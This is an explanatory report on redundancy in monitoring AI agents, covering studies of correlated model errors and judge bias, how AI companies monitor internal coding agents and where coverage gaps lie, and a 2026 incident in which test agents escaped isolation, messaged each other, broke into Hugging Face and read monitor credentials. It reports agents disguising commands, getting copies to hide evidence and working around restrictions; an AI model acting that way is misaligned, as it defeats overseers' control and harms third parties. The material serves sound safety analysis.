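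*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) replaced the students with AI agents, giving the 1986 specification to 23 models through five coding tools and in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. At least two of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Single programs failed on an average of 387 cases and groups of three that voted on the answer failed on an average of 131, though about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

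Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had thought was not at fault. Changing the model, the coding tool or the language does not remove such passages from a specification that all the programs share. Two monitors for Heron would have the same weakness if both used the same written definition of misconduct, since neither would be directed to flag misconduct that the definition left out.

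### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Language models learn from much of the same text, so there is good reason to expect them to share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards. One, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. Leaving out correct answers keeps two good models from looking alike merely because both are usually right.

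HELM questions have three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrongly would choose the same option a third of the time if they were guessing at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random guessing would produce 12.7% agreement, but the average was 42%. Using models from different vendors doesn't guarantee that they differ meaningfully. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

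Kim and colleagues also estimated which factors raise a pair's match rate. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where they lacked architecture data, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. By their estimates, two HELM models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 62% for two average models from the same company.

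In a third dataset, which is closer to the work of a monitor, twenty models scored how well CVs suited job descriptions, and the researchers compared the scores with their own ratings. The models' deviations from those ratings had an average correlation of about 0.65 for pairs from different companies, and sharing a developer made no clear difference.

Some of the accuracy effect may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and a strong model that errs may be more likely to choose one that is nearly right. The match rate is also hard to apply to monitors. If a monitor can only pass or flag an action, two monitors that are both wrong about it must have given the same answer, so the match rate is always 100%. A company needs to know instead how often both are wrong at once.

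### A measure that allows for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that also works with two verdicts. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair. If the models put average probabilities a and b on the right answer, and each question has m options, expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(m − 1). A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree.

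Suppose two models answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each is certain of every answer and gets 80 right. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 0.653. If both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12, and they choose the same wrong option on 9 of those 12, their observed agreement is 0.81 and their CAPA is (0.81 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.45. If they had chosen different wrong options on all 12, their CAPA would be 0.19.

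CAPA can also be calculated for the two monitors in the beta-factor arithmetic. They both miss the same 3.5% of bad events and both catch the same 83.5%, so they agree on 87%. Independent monitors would agree on 82%, so the pair's CAPA is 0.05/0.18, or 0.28.

Goel and colleagues used the measure to study AI judges, models that grade the work of other models. Nine judges marked written answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, using their own knowledge instead of an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67%, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Every judge still showed the bias after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. A judge that shares a model's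 misconception will mark the resulting mistake as correct, and a monitor that resembled Heron could approve Heron's errors for the same reason.

The researchers then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. If that continues, the most capable monitors will also make the most similar errors. Goel and colleagues studied only multiple-choice questions and could not establish a cause, since nobody knows how to make a model less like others without making it worse.

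### Large panels of similar judges

A company might try to overcome shared errors by adding more models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one short text followed from or contradicted another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

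effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The result cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges join the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge was right more often than the panel.

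Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and chose a third of the questions from those on which people disagreed most. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. Human annotators did better, with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, but the right answers were defined by their own majority.

Other panels have done no better. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

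That last figure is of little use in an exam, because nobody knows which model to believe. It is more encouraging for monitoring if any single alert stops the run, because the other monitors can't outvote the one that notices the problem. Studies of majority voting therefore understate what a second monitor can add when one alert is enough, though they also leave out the extra false alarms.

### A different kind of judge, and different evidence

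If most language models make the same mistakes, a checker that works differently might make different ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three current language models. Decision models choose among fixed answers and return probabilities without writing any reasoning. The comparison used 5,003 judgments that people had also made, on material including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers.

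Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes from each of seven sets of graded judgments. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the expected figure would have been 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that answer on similar cases. The figures for the Decider were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of the repeats reflect cases on which the human raters had also disagreed, and on one set of learners' essays the language models repeated the Decider's errors no more often than chance would predict.

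The practical test was a cascade, in which the cheap decision model handles every case and passes the ones it is unsure about to a language model. When Jev went first and the fallback was one of the three original language models, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. Cascades saved money, though, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the decision model.

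The two kinds of judge may differ less than their designs suggest. The Decider started as a language model, and its makers used a model related to one of the three judges to label some of its training data. The result is little evidence about a short program that blocks connections to unlisted addresses, because such a program isn't trained on text.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) varied the evidence as well as the model. Each monitor decided whether to approve an AI agent's proposed payment by checking it against one source, such as the invoice or the company's own record of the supplier. The experiment used twelve small models from four families, spread over three sources, and deliberately provoked errors to see which monitors would fail together.

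Monitors that read the same source wrongly approved the same payments, even when they came from different model families, but monitors that read a different source did not share these errors. Zanolini had registered this prediction before running the confirming experiment on the small models. Tests without a registered prediction gave the same pattern for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2. Wrong refusals of legitimate payments, however, could be shared by monitors that read different sources. These results come from a single preprint about payments, which conveniently have separate records to check them against.

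### What each kind of difference buys

Running the same model again is the easiest form of redundancy and the least useful. It averages out random variation between runs but doesn't remove the mistakes the model makes consistently. A different model from the same company will usually share somewhat fewer of those mistakes, though the evidence on model families is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture made models' errors more similar, while *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had 15 models estimate unfamiliar quantities, found no distinguishable difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

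Changing vendor seems to make checks only a little more independent. Kohli's panel drew on seven model families but was still equivalent to about two independent votes. The stronger reason to change vendor is that judges favour models that resemble them. Kim and colleagues found that some judges substantially overrated models from their own company, so a monitor from outside Heron's family is less likely to accept Heron's mistakes. A second vendor also protects against an outage or a bad update at the first, though none of these experiments measured that benefit.

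Changing the method helps if it changes what can fool the checker. Rao and Callison-Burch's decision models answered the same questions from the same text as the language models, and mostly got the same ones wrong. A fixed rule about network addresses uses entirely different information.

Giving monitors separate evidence has produced the best result so far, but that result has the narrowest support. For Heron, it would mean giving one monitor the agent's transcript and another the separate record kept by the machine that runs the agent's commands. This won't help with harms that leave no trace outside the transcript, such as false advice to a customer, and two monitors can still misread accurate evidence in the same way.

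### From exam questions to missed alerts

Most of this evidence comes from quizzes and grading, which differ from a monitor's work. A monitor reads long records in which almost everything is harmless, and the company can change how readily it flags something by moving a threshold. Two monitors could agree on nearly every ordinary transcript and still differ on the few that matter, or the reverse. Benchmarks also contain wrong and doubtful answer keys, so models that share a correct answer can be counted as sharing an error. An audit of the keys in the estimation study found that this explained little of the overlap there.

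Benchmark questions are also fixed, whereas an agent's bad actions may shift towards those that its monitors all tend to miss. The correlation between monitors' errors could therefore be higher in use than on a benchmark. Benchmarks are good evidence that two AI monitors will miss some of the same things, but they don't reliably measure how many.

As a rough guide, if each of Heron's monitors missed 10% of bad events and their misses had the correlation that Kohli found, about 4.5% of bad events would get past both, compared with 1% if the misses were independent. A company can check this directly by running both monitors on transcripts it knows to be bad. Out of 300 such transcripts, about three would get past both monitors if they were independent, and 13 or 14 if they were as alike as Kohli's judges. An afternoon's testing is enough to show a difference that large, and the result is a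 better basis for choosing a second monitor than which company made it.

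## Monitoring the agents that work inside AI companies

AI companies now have their own models write much of their code, and they use the same models, or closely related ones, to check the work. These agents can edit the company's software and start jobs on its computers. Published accounts of how companies monitor them describe several layers of checking, but the layers often depend on the same policies, machines and text, and some work reaches a monitor late or not at all.

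### How OpenAI watches its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It read the full record of each session, including what the agent saw, the commands it ran and its chain of thought. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from local or custom-built setups. The monitor reviewed sessions after they finished, and the more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

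The monitor caught agents disguising commands and calling other copies of themselves to get past restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI thought the agents were too eager to finish their tasks, and reported no sabotage or scheming. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, cite OpenAI's figure of about 1,000 moderately severe cases over five months. At six or seven cases a day, a small team could read them carefully.

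It is hard to estimate how many cases the monitor missed from the number it caught. OpenAI had one comparison to go on, in which the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, along with others. But employees report only what they happen to notice, and both they and the monitor could miss misconduct that looks like ordinary work. Planting sessions with known misconduct among the real ones would be a harder test.

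When OpenAI chooses a monitor, it has to weigh the monitor's capability against its independence from the agent. In an experiment by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, monitors were better at detecting an agent's hidden side task when they were stronger relative to the agent. This favors using the best model available, but that model is often the one doing the work, and a monitor running on the same model may share the agent's mistakes. OpenAI partly addresses this by having several models, some of them older, read each session. But these are all OpenAI models, and models from one developer tend to make somewhat similar errors.

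According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), one practical reason companies don't use a competitor's model as a monitor is that permission is hard to get. The report also describes how a company can use a monitor it does not fully trust, by showing the monitor invented examples of misconduct by the same model and checking whether it flags them. This works only if the monitor can't tell the invented examples from real ones. 80,000 Hours writes that companies have not yet tested monitors this way at scale because most do not think their models are covering for each other.

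### The work that no monitor reads

Later in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company. They estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports that this range applies to agents that use the models through a programming interface. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%. The March claim was therefore roughly right about coding but did not describe all of the company's agents.

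The estimate describes the system as of July 21, about a week after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that OpenAI was expanding the system during the review, so coverage may have improved since.

Gaps in coverage limit what a second monitor can add. Suppose Heron's monitors read 90% of its work, and bad events are equally common in the other 10%. Two monitors that together miss 3.5% of the bad events they can see will miss

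0.10 + 0.90 × 0.035 = 13%

of all bad events. One monitor that missed 10% but read everything would do better. A gap in coverage acts like a shared cause, since every monitor misses whatever is in it. Connecting the last few odd setups to the monitoring system is tedious, and the cost may look out of proportion to the traffic involved, but here it would help far more than a third monitor.

### A hazard analysis of the whole arrangement

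Even complete coverage would leave the people and procedures around the monitor. Carlucci and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Oxford and the research organisation SaferAI, studied these for a generic AI company that they pieced together from public documents. They used three methods from older safety-critical industries:

- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) examines a plan for missing responsibilities and missing information.
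- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for decisions that become dangerous if someone makes them wrongly, late or not at all.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for ordinary variations in people's work that can add up to harm even though no part has failed.

Researchers using STECA found that the companies' published frameworks described monitoring and access controls in some detail but did not specify who could pause or restrict a model. One named role could approve temporary use of a model before an audit was complete, but none could withdraw that approval. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* notes that companies may have assigned these responsibilities privately. If Heron's company has not, sending each alert to more people will not help, because none of them will know who may stop the run.

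One hazard in the STPA analysis, H-4, is that a company's safeguards don't match what its model can do. This hazard leads to two requirements. The safeguards must always be adequate for the model's abilities and its freedom to act. If they fall behind, the company must notice, and then strengthen them or restrict the model. The next step is to look for decisions that could leave the company in the hazardous state, such as ordering the agent to stop only after the harm has occurred. A slow approval procedure or a late warning could cause this delay.

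Suppose the old version of Heron worked in ten-minute sessions, and the monitor read each session within half an hour of its end. The company then installs a new version that works alone for eight hours at a time. If the new version does something harmful in its first minute, the alert may come eight and a half hours later. The reviewer sees the problem at once but needs a manager's approval to stop Heron, and the manager has gone home. The monitor has worked as designed, and the reviewer and the manager have both done their jobs.

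A second monitor that read the same finished sessions would catch more misconduct, but no sooner. To act in time, the company would have to monitor Heron as it works, hold its riskiest commands for approval, or let the reviewer on duty stop a run. Carlucci and colleagues assume that, as well as late review, their generic company requires human approval for commands outside an approved list and has classifiers that can block some actions immediately.

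Their FRAM analysis is the most relevant to redundancy, because it traces what the different checks have in common. It identifies these shared dependencies:

| Shared dependency | What relies on it | How several checks could weaken together |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and permissions | Developers, the agent, code review and monitoring | Pressure for speed leads staff to loosen all the rules |
| Computing infrastructure | The agent, and the tools that log and monitor it | A fault affects both the work and the record of it |
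| The company's codebase | The agent's next task, the tests, and reviewers' idea of normal code | The agent's habitual mistakes enter the tests meant to catch them |
| The agent's explanation of its work | The developer who submits the code and the person who reviews it | Both look for what the agent says it did |

The policies could weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. Staff might grant a few exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the amount of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable by itself. But a rule that has never caught anything might be useless or might guard against something rare, and a company that judges rules only by their past alerts can't tell which.

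The agent's explanation is easier to deal with. A reviewer could read Heron's code and write down what it appears to do before seeing Heron's explanation. That takes longer, so the company might reserve it for changes to security and monitoring.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how companies intend to operate, and did not confirm that any of these problems occurs in practice. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, so their list may leave out scenarios that those models all miss. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, which would not hold for an agent trying to avoid its monitors. The analysis is most useful as a list of possible problems for a company to check against its own records.

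### Monitoring at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on some of the private information that Carlucci and colleagues lacked. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored the models. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to detect and stop it.

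Monitoring was one reason for both halves of that conclusion. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could fail against a capable opponent. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell from the published findings which company's monitoring was better.

A METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's agent monitoring, which had gaps in its coverage. 80,000 Hours explains that agents usually have the same permissions as the employee using them, including permission to start jobs on cloud computers, and that the agent monitoring did not cover some of those jobs. Carlucci and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff read only roughly thirty summaries a week, after automated systems had selected and condensed the cases.

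At that rate, even the reviewers' performance is slow to measure. If three of the thirty summaries were planted cases, the company would need about three months to collect the 40 required to notice that a reviewer's miss rate had risen from 10% to 35%. It could plant more, but reviewers would then have less time for real cases.

The METR researcher thought that Anthropic's monitoring would often miss a single bad action but would catch a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, because the model would need many actions to achieve anything. If each action independently had a 5% chance of triggering an alert, 60 actions would give a 95% chance of at least one alert. But if the monitor didn't recognise that kind of action at all, it could miss all 60.

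Other records make such a complete failure less likely. 80,000 Hours notes that a rogue deployment would also show up in cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring. Companies keep these records for other purposes, and the records don't depend on an AI model's judgement of a transcript. But someone has to compare them with the agents' logs, and an unexpected bill may go unnoticed for weeks.

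Most AI monitors also rely on the agent's chain of thought. METR found that the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitors that read it were likely to work. But if training teaches a model to write reasoning that merely looks acceptable, every monitor that reads it will become less reliable. For this reason, OpenAI tries to avoid grading models' reasoning during training, but it has reported doing so accidentally with several models. It found no clear harm to monitoring, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

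A fall in the number of alerts is hard to interpret. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) credited the company's internal monitoring with finding relevant incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR warned that much better behaviour in a future model could be more concerning, since the model might have learned to escape detection. Outsiders would need deep access to the company's systems to tell whether it had.

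### When the agent builds its own overseer

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. The figure covers all merged code, so Claude's share of the monitoring software may be larger or smaller. The concern extends beyond Anthropic. Carlucci and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged its internal coding agents can read the code of their own safeguards and may try to change it.

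An agent can weaken its monitor without meaning to. Suppose Heron wrongly assumes that every log entry includes a user's name. It writes a monitor that skips entries without one, and then writes tests in which every entry has a name. The monitor passes all its tests but misses every automated job, because those log entries have no user name. A person who wrote the tests from the requirements, without reading Heron's code, would be more likely to include an entry with no name.

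Above all, Heron should not work on the parts of the monitoring system where a small error could disable a whole check without anyone noticing. These include the code that selects which sessions to monitor, the monitor's instructions and alarm thresholds, and the planted test cases with their answers. Heron also should not be able to approve or install changes to them. It could more safely write the screen that displays alerts, as long as reviewers can still open the original records.

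Taking away Heron's power to approve changes to the monitoring code would cause little disruption, but banning it from writing that code would cause more. Suppose monitoring code makes up 3% of everything the company merges, and Heron writes 80% of the company's code, including 80% of the monitoring code. If people wrote all the monitoring code, the human-written share of the company's code would rise only from 20% to 22.4%, but the monitoring team would have to write five times as much code as before. If the team did not grow, its updates would take longer, and the monitor could fall behind each new version of Heron (hazard H-4).

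A reasonable compromise is to let Heron draft changes to the less sensitive monitoring code, while one person reviews them and another writes the tests. Anthropic already requires human review before code enters its shared codebases, and runs automated tests that flag changes to important security properties. However, Carlucci and colleagues report that Anthropic's research code enters the main codebase less consistently, so a monitor that began as a research project might not go through all of these checks.

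AI judges tend to favour models that resemble them, which can bias a company's ratings of its own AI's work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, and noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% figure may therefore be too high. Any change to the rating model or its instructions between the two dates could also have affected the apparent growth.

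People could check the result by rating 400 randomly chosen pieces of work, enough to estimate a share of 26% to within about four percentage points. At half an hour each, that would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time, which is a modest amount of work for a figure that may influence safety decisions. The raters should not be people whose standing depends on the answer.

An outside estimate gives a partial check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for most of the gain. But the estimate measures speed, which a company could double while people still led nearly all the work. METR also depended on data, surveys and interviews that Anthropic provided, and the public version omits most of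 the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

### An outage that monitoring caused

A monitor can also damage the systems it runs on. On December 11, 2024, new monitoring software took down OpenAI's services, according to the company's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*. The software collected data on the health of OpenAI's computers, not the behaviour of its models, but an AI monitor could fail in much the same way.

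OpenAI ran hundreds of clusters, groups of computers that work together, each managed by software called a control plane. The new service caused every computer in a cluster to send the control plane requests that took a lot of work to process, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. In most of the large clusters, the control plane became overloaded and stopped working.

The programs that served customers could largely run without the control plane, but they relied on it to find one another. Each computer kept a temporary copy of the addresses it needed, so the programs kept working for a while and the installation continued. The services began to fail as the copies expired over the next 20 minutes. OpenAI had tested the software on a cluster too small to reveal the problem. It had checked the software's memory and processor use, but not the load it put on the control plane.

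The alarms alerted engineers at 3:13 p.m., three minutes before customers noticed anything, and the engineers had found the cause by 3:16. But they needed the control plane to remove the new software, and it was too overloaded for them to access. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, nearly four and a half hours after the disruption began. A second alarm would not have helped, because the engineers already knew what was wrong.

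OpenAI's hundreds of clusters did not protect it either, because it installed the same software on all of them within half an hour. Heron's company could update its monitors one site at a time, and wait long enough at each for delayed problems to appear. It could also avoid updating both monitors on the same day. However, a fix for a known weakness would then take longer to reach every site.

OpenAI promised more gradual installations, tests that introduce faults, and less dependence on the control plane. It also promised emergency access that would work when the normal route was blocked. Heron's company would need something similar to stop an agent during an outage, but a key that bypasses the usual controls would be dangerous if Heron or a dishonest employee got hold of it. The company could require two people to use the key, as 80,000 Hours says Anthropic and OpenAI do for access to the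 files that make up their models. It would then need more than two keyholders, because otherwise one person's absence could lock everyone out.

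## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: which alarms fired and who acted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the break-in, but the tests either continued or resumed within days. Hugging Face discovered and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Some of the failures were in detection, but the more serious ones came after someone had noticed a problem.

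### The warnings before the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran it in an environment with no direct internet access, and the agents got the software they needed from Artifactory, a package service OpenAI hosted on its own machines. Agents working on separate tasks began using the service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

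| Date | What happened | Who or what noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team | Research continued |
| June 27 | Agents probed the research network | A security monitoring tool | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | The package service was down after heavy agent traffic | An outage alert | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
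| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | Testing continued |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Hugging Face | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Accounts linked to the package service behaved oddly | A security monitoring tool | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | The two companies' findings matched | Both companies | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

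In May, people noticed the problem without any alarm. OpenAI's report does not describe what the team did next, and the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board in early July. The agents that set up a new message board on July 8 had trained while the old one existed, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their restrictions. If someone had acted on the May observation, these agents would have had less practice getting around restrictions.

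The alert on June 27 came about a day after agents had gained administrator access to the package service. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. They advised against stopping, and OpenAI does not explain why. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so signs of hacking looked like a normal part of it.

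If so, a second monitoring tool would probably have produced a second alert that staff dismissed for the same reason. A company testing Heron's hacking skill could avoid this by listing beforehand the machines Heron may attack. The person on call then only has to check whether Heron touched anything else, rather than judge how much hacking is normal for a hacking test.

On July 5 the alarm was for an outage, but it led responders to an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a serious compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service without the weakness that the agents had used. Testing resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had their new message board.

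In reliability engineering terms, OpenAI had repaired a root cause but left a coupling factor in place, so the next flaw in the shared service would again expose every test that relied on it. Someone who combined the June and July findings might have seen this, since the June responders had already identified the message board. But their knowledge had not reached the leaders overseeing the July response.

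### A shared login and a shared store of keys

OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login for the package service, so agents on unrelated tasks could read and write in the same place, and a discovery by one became available to the rest. Agents also used the login as a starting point to obtain administrator access. A shared login can also make investigation harder, because the service's records may not identify which run used it.

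Giving each run its own login would have been sensible but not sufficient. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, it removed the shared login from new workloads, but the agents still communicated through the service because several of them could still write to it.

On July 19, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets, meaning passwords and keys, from an internal store. These included credentials for sensors that OpenAI's security monitoring tool depended on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* identifies this tool as the one that had raised the alert.

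OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials. Depending on what the credentials permitted, an agent might have been able to silence a sensor or send it false readings. The monitor's independence from the agents therefore depended partly on a credential store that the agents could open. Heron's company could keep its monitors' keys in a separate store with separate administrators, though it would then have to run both stores. The separation would add little protection if the same master password opened both.

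### Safeguards that the test left out

OpenAI normally runs its released models with several safeguards. Filters block dangerous hacking requests, instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds, and in a mode called auto-review, another model checks actions that need special permission. The July tests ran without these safeguards. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) adds that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, were also inactive.

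OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do and a filter that blocks hacking would have hidden that. But the same reason doesn't apply to every safeguard. A monitor that silently alerts a person wouldn't affect the measurement, and neither would a rule that blocks only attacks on machines outside the test. Instructions to stay within bounds might affect it, because they could also make a model try less hard at the assigned task.

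OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on training runs for its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools, so models with their hacking filters removed had less supervision than models writing ordinary code.

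After the incident, OpenAI tested what the missing safeguards would have done. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software it uses in production cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task by a factor of more than 100. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI tried. OpenAI can't tell from recordings how the agents would have responded to being blocked, and these agents were unusually persistent. The results still suggest that OpenAI already had safeguards that would have helped, but lacked a rule for when a test could run without them.

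### Hugging Face as an unplanned second detector

Hugging Face did what a good second check should do, though it was not part of OpenAI's oversight. It had its own staff and records, and no interest in keeping the tests running. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in an account at an outside storage service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own incident, and had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service in its investigation.

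Each company had made these discoveries before they compared their findings, so the match was strong evidence that they were investigating the same event. Their published accounts are less independent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the 23-page report that Hugging Face released on July 29. That probably made the report more complete, but its agreement with OpenAI's later account is weaker evidence than the match on July 20. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike, and Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that outside forensic specialists supported Hugging Face.

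OpenAI's discovery depended partly on luck. Its July 19 alert concerned an attack on its own systems that had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, OpenAI might have learned what had happened only when Hugging Face traced the address in its records. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a worried customer. Each company had part of the explanation and no reason to share it with the other.

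A victim is also a poor substitute for a planned check. Hugging Face noticed the agents only after they had entered its systems, and it could replace passwords but had no power to stop OpenAI's tests. The agents had run commands on 41 of its production servers and taken credentials for several of its internal services, so its records, though separate from OpenAI's, were not safely out of the agents' reach. A smaller company might have noticed nothing. Heron's developer could make better use of outsiders by publishing a contact for reports of suspicious agents, and by checking its own logs whenever a company its agents might target announces a break-in.

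### Overlapping barriers

OpenAI's report concludes that every security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". Under OpenAI's new rules, high-risk workloads run behind two layers of network isolation, one around the agent's environment and one in the surrounding group of machines. OpenAI also wants to prevent a workload, or a compromised service, from changing its own network limits. An agent would then have to get past both layers to reach the internet.

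The second layer adds little protection when a single cause opens a gap in both layers. Likely causes include a shared list of permitted destinations, an administrator account that controls both layers, and one team that configures both and makes the same mistake twice.

On September 20, a month after OpenAI announced that it was isolating risky workloads more strictly, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The cause was a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. If the stricter isolation also covered that run, both layers of protection had the same gap. Almost every network needs to look up addresses, so two teams could each allow this kind of exception without consulting the other.

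Monitoring worked better than isolation on that occasion. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. Comparable discoveries in May and June had not led to any pause. One success can't establish how often the monitors miss an escape, but it is better evidence than a simulation because it happened in ordinary operation.

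### How many chances the new monitors provide

OpenAI describes its expanded monitoring as layered. According to Diario TI, the first layer is a set of lightweight detectors that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. They pass suspicious cases to an AI reviewer, which reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. The reviewer passes cases on to an investigating agent, which can read the whole history. For sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network records and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

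These layers are not four separate chances to catch an escape. They work in sequence, so a case that one layer dismisses normally goes no further. Suppose that the detectors, the reviewer and the investigator each recognise 90% of the bad cases they see, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they catch

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 73%

which is worse than any one of them would do alone. The sequence saves computing power and spares people from false alarms, as in the earlier arrangement where two monitors both had to alert.

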